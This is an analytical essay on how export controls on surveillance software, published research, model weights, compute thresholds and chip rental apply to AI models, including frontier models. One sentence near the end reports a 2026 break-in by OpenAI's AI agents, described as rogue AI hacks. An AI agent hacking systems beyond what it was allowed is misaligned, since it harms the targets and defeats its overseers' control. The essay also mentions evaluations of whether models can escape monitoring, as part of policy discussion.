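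The 2022 Wassenaar list denies information security software the exemption for products that shops sell to anyone, but still allows it the public-domain exemption. American controls on published encryption therefore go further than the shared list requires. They also show that a government can control one kind of published software by writing an explicit exception. Encryption is fairly easy to control this way because an engineer can usually tell whether a program encrypts messages. It is much harder to write a rule that covers a network for matching faces in police footage but not one for unlocking a phone.

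Ruohonen and Kimppa see parallels between the cryptography debates of the 1990s and the later dispute over intrusion software. They think such export controls can affect cross-border research, education and freedom of speech. The speech concern is most direct for source code, because programmers read it to learn how something works. Requiring a licence to post code therefore also means requiring one to explain a method to other people.

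### Five ways to pass on a model

The imaginary Heron group works at a university in the EU and has a model that matches pedestrians between cameras. A foreign camera maker on the US Entity List wants the group's work. The table shows how export controls would apply to five things the group might provide, and to the same things from an American group.

| What the group provides | Under EU rules | Under US rules |
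|---|---|---|
| A conference paper on Heron | No licence | No licence |
| A public dataset of faces | No licence | No licence |
| Heron's weights, open to all | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished weights, sent only to the camera maker | Licence if the model is listed, or if a rule for unlisted items, such as Article 5, applies | Licence usually needed because of the Entity List |
| Hands-on help in adapting the weights | Licence if it passes on listed know-how, and in some weapons and military cases | Licence usually needed if it passes on unpublished technology |

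The EU list has no entry for person re-identification, so the group can submit, present and post its paper without using any exemption. If the paper instead explained how to develop spyware, a listed subject, and the exemptions for reporting security flaws did not apply, the European group might need a licence before sending even a draft abroad. An American group could send the same draft to a conference without a licence.

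The face dataset MS-Celeb-1M is probably neither software nor technology under export law, because photographs are not programs and don't tell an engineer how to build anything. A face-recognition model still cannot learn without them. The US rule mentions a "computer-readable dataset" among the things a researcher may submit for publication, and a public dataset is exempt from the controls in any case. Export law would have given authorities no reason to examine MS-Celeb-1M before Microsoft released it.

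Weights are also hard to classify, because the EU defines software as a collection of programs, and weights are numbers that a program uses. This hardly matters once they are public, since the exemption covers both software and technology. A developer's licence terms could matter more, because the definition of "in the public domain" concerns restrictions on passing the material on. A ban on certain uses, such as Meta's ban on military use of Llama, probably leaves a model in the public domain, but limits on who can have a copy might not.

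If Heron's weights are already online, emailing a copy to the camera maker changes nothing, because the file is public. If the group never published the weights, or retrained them on the company's own footage and sent back the new version, EU law treats the email as an ordinary export of software. The group would need a licence if the software fitted an entry on the control list, such as the one for software that searches intercepted communications and maps a target's contacts. Unlisted software could also need a licence, because Article 4 covers items meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and member states can add items of their own. If the only concern is repression by the police, the main EU-wide control is Article 5. Under the Council of the European Union's guidelines, it applies only if covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design. It would probably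 not cover a general tracking model, but it might cover a version retrained for a secret police unit.

American rules are stricter when the recipient is on the Entity List. A supplier often needs a licence to send such a company even an ordinary item, if the item falls under the regulations. Published software does not fall under them, so an American laboratory could need a licence to email Hikvision an unpublished file that it could legally post on a website for Hikvision to download.

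In principle, EU export controls can still apply to published work. The European Commission says that the exemptions apply only to listed items, while Article 5 covers unlisted ones. EU law also counts making software available online to people abroad as an export. In theory, an authority could tell a group that it needed a licence to post a tool designed for covert surveillance. But the authority would have to link the tool to a repressive use, which is difficult when the group has no customer. No government is known to have used Article 5 even against an ordinary sale.

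### Controls on technical help

Published weights often need more work before they are useful to the police. An engineer may have to retrain the model on local footage, set the threshold for alerts and connect the system to a watchlist. Under the EU regulation, such work counts as technical assistance. *The new EU dual use regulation enters into force*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, quotes a definition that includes repairs, development, testing and "any other technical service". The definition also covers instruction, advice and training, even by telephone.

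The controls on technical assistance are much narrower than its definition. Listed technology can take the form of spoken instruction, so an engineer who explains unpublished methods for developing spyware to a colleague abroad may need a licence. Article 8 adds a control on help with listed items. According to the *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance*, from the University of Liège's ESU, it applies when the helper knows of a use named in Article 4 or has been informed of one by the authority. Those uses do not include internal repression, although Article 5 is meant to address it.

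Whether the EU regulation requires a licence also depends on where people meet. If an engineer from the camera maker visits the Heron group in Europe, he generally needs no licence while he is there, but he would need one to take listed technology home. The regulation also mostly does not apply if a European engineer travels to the customer and works only with what she finds there. However, sending listed material from Europe, or opening it remotely from the customer's office, does count as an export. National law may go further, as with Germany's controls on technical support for surveillance tools.

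These rules leave a gap when someone helps a repressive police force in person. An interior ministry could download Heron and invite one of its makers to spend a month adapting it to 5,000 street cameras. If she brought no files and sent none afterwards, she would need no licence in most member states, even if she knew that the ministry wanted to find protesters, because neither Heron nor the finished system is on the EU list. If she did the same work at home and emailed the finished software, Article 5 might apply, because software would cross the border.

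American rules can cover more of this help when the customer is on the Entity List. But technology arising from fundamental research also falls outside the regulations, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. Listing SenseTime in 2019 therefore did not in itself forbid MIT researchers from writing papers with the company. A private project to improve SenseTime's products would have been much riskier.

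Universities may still face more questions about such partnerships. European governments are adopting research security policies, and SIPRI (2025) has examined the risks and opportunities of linking these policies with export controls.

### Should the exemption be narrower?

One argument for narrowing the exemption is that, oddly, a developer may need permission to give a file to one camera maker but not to publish it for all of them. Publication is also the hardest kind of transfer to reverse. The European Commission justifies controls on technology by arguing that someone with the know-how can make as many machines as he wants, while someone who has only a machine can copy parts of it. It adds that exported technology is almost impossible to recover. Both points apply at least as strongly to open weights, which anyone can copy perfectly and run without knowing how the developer trained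 them.

American law already treats some ready-made files differently from ideas. Under § 734.7, software posted online for producing certain firearms stays under control if someone can feed it straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Such a file replaces much of a gunsmith's skill, just as finished weights replace much of the skill needed to train a model. A government could therefore control the most dangerous weights and leave papers alone. This seems to me the best argument for change, because such a control would not require a license to discuss methods.

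The comparison is weaker for models used in surveillance. A file for printing a gun frame has one obvious purpose, but carmakers, hospitals and police forces can all use the same person detector, which may be harmless in nearly all the places where people download it.

Licensing authorities would also struggle to apply their usual criteria to a publication. They ask where an item is going, who will use it and for what, but anyone anywhere can download a public file for any purpose. An authority that based its decisions on the worst likely user would have to refuse every application, turning the licence requirement into a ban. It would also have to monitor university servers and code-sharing sites worldwide. Bromley and Maletta point out that controls on electronic transfers need skills such as digital forensics, which smaller states may lack.

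A ban on publication would bind only researchers in countries that enforced it. Researchers in China, which applies neither the Wassenaar nor the EU list, already publish a great deal of this research. A ban would also deprive outsiders of the kind of papers Adam Harvey used to trace face datasets to vendors. European researchers could invoke academic freedom, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, but the Commission says this does not exempt them from export rules.

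Removing the public-domain exemption would by itself do very little about surveillance. Heron is uncontrolled because no control-list entry describes it, and it would stay uncontrolled without the exemption. Governments would first have to list tracking or face recognition, and few have been willing to control even the finished products.

Export controls could do more about private help. The EU could extend Article 8 to internal repression and to unlisted surveillance tools, so that an engineer working in a ministry's office would need the same permission as a company selling the ministry software. This would not restrict papers or public weights, and it would apply to someone who knows the customer. It would be hard to enforce, since a video call leaves less evidence than a shipment, but larger projects usually involve contracts, invoices and travel that investigators can find.

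## Could similar controls limit the spread of frontier-model capabilities?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments could probably use export controls to delay the spread of its newest abilities by a few months, as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. They could do much less to limit the abilities of models that anyone can already download, and those models are enough for many police forces.

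### How frontier models differ from surveillance tools

Five features explain most of the record of the surveillance controls. Frontier models are easier to control than surveillance technology in some of these respects and harder in others. The company counts in the table come from SIPRI.

| Feature | Surveillance tools | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Can a control list define the item? | Mostly, because a finished system has one main purpose | Only by a stand-in for ability, such as the computing used in training |
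| How many suppliers are there? | 188 known companies, including 43 makers of spyware | A few American companies lead, with Chinese developers of open-weight models some months behind |
| Can anyone see a transfer? | Often, through contracts, installation and support | Yes if the model stays on the developer's servers, no if people download it |
| Do the suppliers' governments agree? | Partly, though China applies neither main list | No, and American policy has changed direction several times since January 2025 |
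| Does a refusal hold? | Rarely, because other makers can sell | Until an open-weight model catches up |

The main advantage of controlling frontier models is that they have few suppliers. A police force that can't buy spyware in the EU has 27 known makers left to try, while a customer cut off by the leading American developers has no equally good model to buy and must wait until somebody publishes one.

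That wait may be short. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a September 2026 test in which an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic, the American maker of Claude, had held Mythos Preview back from general release five months earlier because it considered the model too dangerous. This is one comparison of one ability, and the gap may be longer for others.

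A control has to start within the gap to do any good. If an open-weight rival appears *g* months after a frontier model, and the control takes effect *w* months after that model, the control helps for

max(0, *g* − *w*)

months. The Wassenaar members normally change their list once a year, and the European Commission amended the EU list six times between September 2021 and December 2025. Suppose that new entries take effect once a year and that models appear at random times in between. Then *w* can be anything from 0 to 12 months, and the average benefit is *g*²/24. With a gap of five months, that comes to about one month, even if nobody needs any time to negotiate the entry.

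Governments can avoid the wait by writing an entry that covers future models, but describing models that nobody has built yet is harder than describing an IMSI catcher.

### Why "specially designed" excludes a general-purpose model

The EU's definition of a cyber-surveillance item looks like a possible starting point because it doesn't name particular technologies. Suppose a company in Paris sells a language model that writes code, answers medical questions and summarises documents, and a foreign interior ministry wants a copy for reading intercepted messages.

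The model meets most of the conditions in Article 2(20). It can analyse data, the messages come from a telecommunication system, and their writers are natural persons who don't know that the police are reading them. But the item must also be "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines means that the maker developed it mainly for that purpose. The Paris company developed its model for anyone who works with text, so the model does not meet this condition, however well it suits the ministry.

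The ministry could then train the model further on 20,000 intercepted messages that its officers had sorted. The new version would be specially designed for covert surveillance, but Article 5 would not apply, because the ministry would have made it in its own country and no software would have left the EU after the original sale. If the Paris company did the same training and sent back the result, it might need a licence. Language models have made this kind of adaptation easy, and sometimes a written instruction is enough.

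Removing "specially designed" would make the rule too broad. It would cover anything capable of supporting covert surveillance, including every good language model, database software and spreadsheets. The Amsterdam researchers' proposed test, which looks for design features suited to covert surveillance, would not help much either. A general model has no separate surveillance feature, because it uses the same weights to identify a dissident's message and an unpaid invoice.

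### Weights and the limit of 10^26 operations

The US government tried to define models by their ability instead of their purpose. In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on chips and model weights. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) says the controls on weights applied to "certain closed" models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives national security and foreign policy as the grounds for the rule and does not include repression among them.

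The new entry, 4E091, covered closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and required a licence for every destination, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS considered the amount of computing a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It is also convenient, because a developer can work it out before training starts and nobody has to agree on a test of performance.

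Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could use an exception unless they were exporting to a country under an arms embargo. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also covered some weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if they were helping to train a controlled model for companies headquartered in certain countries. The entry did not cover open-weight models, in line with the general exemption for published work.

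Industry and several US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). So there is no record of licences or refusals by which to judge 4E091.

An entry written in January 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered most of one leading company's new models within two years. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in response to a proposal from OpenAI for limits on the most advanced models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training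 with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises.

Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which now account for most of the growth in ability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories also need it to run experiments and produce training data.

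If training methods become *a* times as efficient each year, the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls from *C*₀ to

*C*₀ / *a*^*t*

after *t* years. With *a* at 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2027. A fixed threshold then misses more and more models that can do what the controlled ones did. Governments could lower it, and Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to reduce the similar threshold in American AI safety laws to 10^25. They would have to go on lowering it, however, and each cut would bring in more models from companies far behind the leaders.

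Kaplan's statement concerns "most" models, which allows for exceptions. In a LessWrong thread started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the old entry would still have covered the few models that worry officials most, at least for now.

A limit based on a different number might not work better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3, another OpenAI model, had 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's combined index of ability tests and GPT-4.5 scored 137, because of later training that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

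Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers don't pay for low loss. Surveillance vendors can similarly avoid the Wassenaar entry for internet monitoring by leaving out the mapping of contacts. Scores on tests of the finished model are harder to manipulate, because a developer would have to weaken its product or deceive the testers. But these scores are available only after training, and a licensing authority would need testers it trusted.

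### Access to models on a developer's servers

Most customers of the leading American AI companies use models on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off their access. In a directive dated 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

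Anthropic disagreed with the government's reasons but took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. The government had agreed to lift the controls by 1 July (Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, in The Express Tribune, 2026). Both models were due to return to users with the Commerce Department's permission (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

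No surveillance control has ever worked so quickly or on so many customers. One order to one company ended access everywhere, without agreement in Vienna or Brussels. But the order treated a secret police force and a children's hospital in Canada the same, whereas an ordinary export licence covers a particular buyer and use. It also ended too soon to show whether it would have kept working, since customers could wait a few weeks or use another company's model in the meantime.

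A narrower order could name particular customers or types of customer. Developers can enforce such an order because they hold account records and can see how people use their models. OpenAI has already closed accounts whose users were planning surveillance or harassment. A customer can still buy access through a reseller or a subsidiary, and OpenAI and Google could legally sell to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies on US blacklists.

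Surveillance vendors can also offer their products as remote services. A company in Rotterdam could run face search software on its own servers, and a foreign police force could upload photographs and receive a list of sightings without ever having a copy of the software. States have not settled whether this counts as an export, so the company might not need a licence for the service, even though it would need one to let the police download the software.

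The gap in controls on remote use probably matters more for repression than any government decision about frontier models. A vendor that provides software remotely knows its customer and can end the customer's use at once by withdrawing the service, which is rarely possible after a sale. Governments could treat remote use as an export wherever the software would need a licence. This would not restrict researchers' publications, but it would not cover products that fall outside every control-list entry and catch-all provision.

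### Renting chips abroad

Companies that want to train their own models need large numbers of advanced chips. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent them in a data centre elsewhere. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to restricted customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore subsidiary. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17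 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future exports.

Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 of them. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run gets 40% of that speed in practice, 750 chips running for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) perform

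750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

operations. A customer just below the threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, but only about one year to reach 10^25. When BIS wrote the weights entry, this would have kept such a customer well away from the frontier. It is less reassuring now that many Claude models have used considerably less than 10^26. A customer could also rent from several data centres, because the rule adds their computing together only if the centres are linked. Unlinked centres are awkward for one large training run but suit separate experiments.

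Even so, the rule has a better chance of working than most surveillance controls. Like Article 5 of the EU regulation, it relies on the supplier's knowledge, but of facts the supplier can check. Chips can be counted, and the location of a customer's headquarters is usually public. It is much harder to establish whether a ministry will use software for repression. Chips also seem to be the component that Chinese police suppliers have found hardest to replace, and BIS can tell exporters exactly which chips it means.

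Outsiders disagree about how much protection is left. backslashN worried that algorithmic progress undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips, because a small unmonitored group might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the best methods of 2026. Anthropic has not disclosed the figures that would settle the question.

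The rule does almost nothing to limit surveillance that uses existing models. The Qianyue monitoring tool reportedly relied on a version of Llama small enough to run on a gaming computer. An interior ministry that reads a province's messages needs more computing power, but probably far fewer than 750 H100s, and it can buy older or Chinese chips.

### Copying abilities through distillation

Customers receive a model's answers even if its developer never publishes the weights. In distillation, another developer collects these answers and trains its own model on them, much as an agency fine-tunes a model on its censors' decisions. The new model learns mainly what the questions covered, so the second developer has to choose its questions well.

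The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to gather answers from American frontier models. This is difficult to detect because the questions can be spread over many accounts. A million questions spread over 2,000 accounts for a month is about 17 per account per day, fewer than many programmers ask. The American company can detect the coordination only by comparing accounts, for example by payment details, timing or similar wording.

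Nobody has shown how much of China's progress came from distillation. The committee attributes much of it to abilities extracted from American models, but the American companies in a position to notice the extraction also compete with the Chinese developers. Zhipu quickly came close to matching Mythos Preview, which fits the committee's account but could also be the result of independent research. The committee also found that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models, so part of the transfer happens through ordinary business.

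Export licensing is a poor tool against distillation, because a customer who gives a false name will not apply for a licence. One of the committee's five sets of recommendations is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", and another concerns sharing information about threats and strengthening defences. Penalising a company afterwards is similar to putting it on the Entity List, and Zhipu was already on that list when it released the model that approached Mythos Preview, though the company might have done better without the restrictions. Developers can act faster than a government investigation by checking identities, limiting suspicious accounts and exchanging warnings. These measures also make access harder for honest customers, particularly in countries where many people have no acceptable proof of identity.

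### Controls, openness or safeguards

Supporters of controls point out that nobody can recall a published model. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. It also cites attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool and a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a serious example of how open weights can help hackers. But the committee worries mainly about American dependence on Chinese software, which is an import problem, and US export controls can't keep Chinese models out of South Korea.

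Opponents argue that controls would mostly hurt the country that imposes them. A public comment on the January 2025 rule, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, calls the spread of models a "resource" because developers learn from how people around the world use them. That is a good argument for selling access to American models abroad. It is a weaker argument for open weights, because developers can't see how people use copies on their own machines.

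The June order gave defenders of open models a better argument. Foreign hospitals, companies and universities that relied on Fable 5 could lose it overnight on instructions from a government they didn't elect, whereas nobody can switch off a downloaded model. A government that wants its allies to use American AI has reason to take that worry seriously. Open weights also let researchers examine a model directly, and cheap models put pressure on large companies to lower their prices.

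Another approach is to restrict particular customers. The US government has moved in this direction. The November rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, and BIS dropped the entry that depended on a model's training. Rules based on the customer don't affect most trade and research. They work only where a supplier knows who its customer is, so they suit chips and hosted models but not public downloads.

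Developers can also add safeguards. Kaplan proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities with checks on whether it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to its developer's research. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These proposals are meant to keep humans in control of advanced AI rather than to prevent police abuse, but they could help a licensing authority, which otherwise has to guess what a model can do. A safeguard that only the developer applies stops working once someone else has the weights.

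Rules can fail to cover dangerous events even when they apply to the right companies. California's AI safety law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing that law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, considers the veto a mistake.

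How much the disagreement matters depends on the abuse a government wants to prevent. A newer model can make a large difference in attacks on computer networks, so a five-month delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. Sorting posts, translating calls and writing files on dissidents need far less ability, and police already have models on their computers that do these tasks reasonably well. Preventing repression is therefore a weak reason to control frontier models, but still a good reason to control what surveillance vendors build and whom they serve.

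### China's decision

China is now the main source of strong open-weight models, so its government has more influence than any Western licensing authority over how quickly others catch up with the frontier. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm endorsement of open weights. In the same speech, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise place equal emphasis on development and security.

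Webster infers from the continued releases by DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot that officials have not considered the risks unacceptable, since they could have stopped the releases. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investors and cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American products. These companies also have limited access to chips and struggle to serve many users while training their next models, so they benefit from publishing weights that customers can run on chips they supply themselves.

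American chip controls may therefore encourage the open releases that worry Congress. The November rule could add to this effect by making rented computing scarcer. It could also slow the training of new models, leaving fewer to release, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models. Chinese platforms require several layers of identity checks, the authorities monitor them closely, and the models have some political censorship built in. The strongest models can also need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. A dissident group that managed to run one would still have to reach the public through platforms the state controls.

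A serious threat to China's own computer networks seems a more likely trigger. When Webster wrote in August, the US and British governments had jointly rated the hacking abilities of recent leading Chinese models as significantly behind. The September test of Zhipu's newest model and the attacks in South Korea have made that rating less reassuring. Beijing would presumably worry more about an attack on a large Chinese bank than about one in Seoul.

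Some restrictions may already be coming for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If China stopped publishing those models and the gap between frontier and open models grew from five months to twelve, the average benefit of a yearly control list would rise from about one month to six.

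If China restricted downloads of its best models, it would not do much for people under surveillance. Published models would remain in use, and Chinese police could presumably still get the newest ones from domestic companies. Foreign police could buy a finished system from a Chinese vendor, since the Chinese government could still approve the sale.
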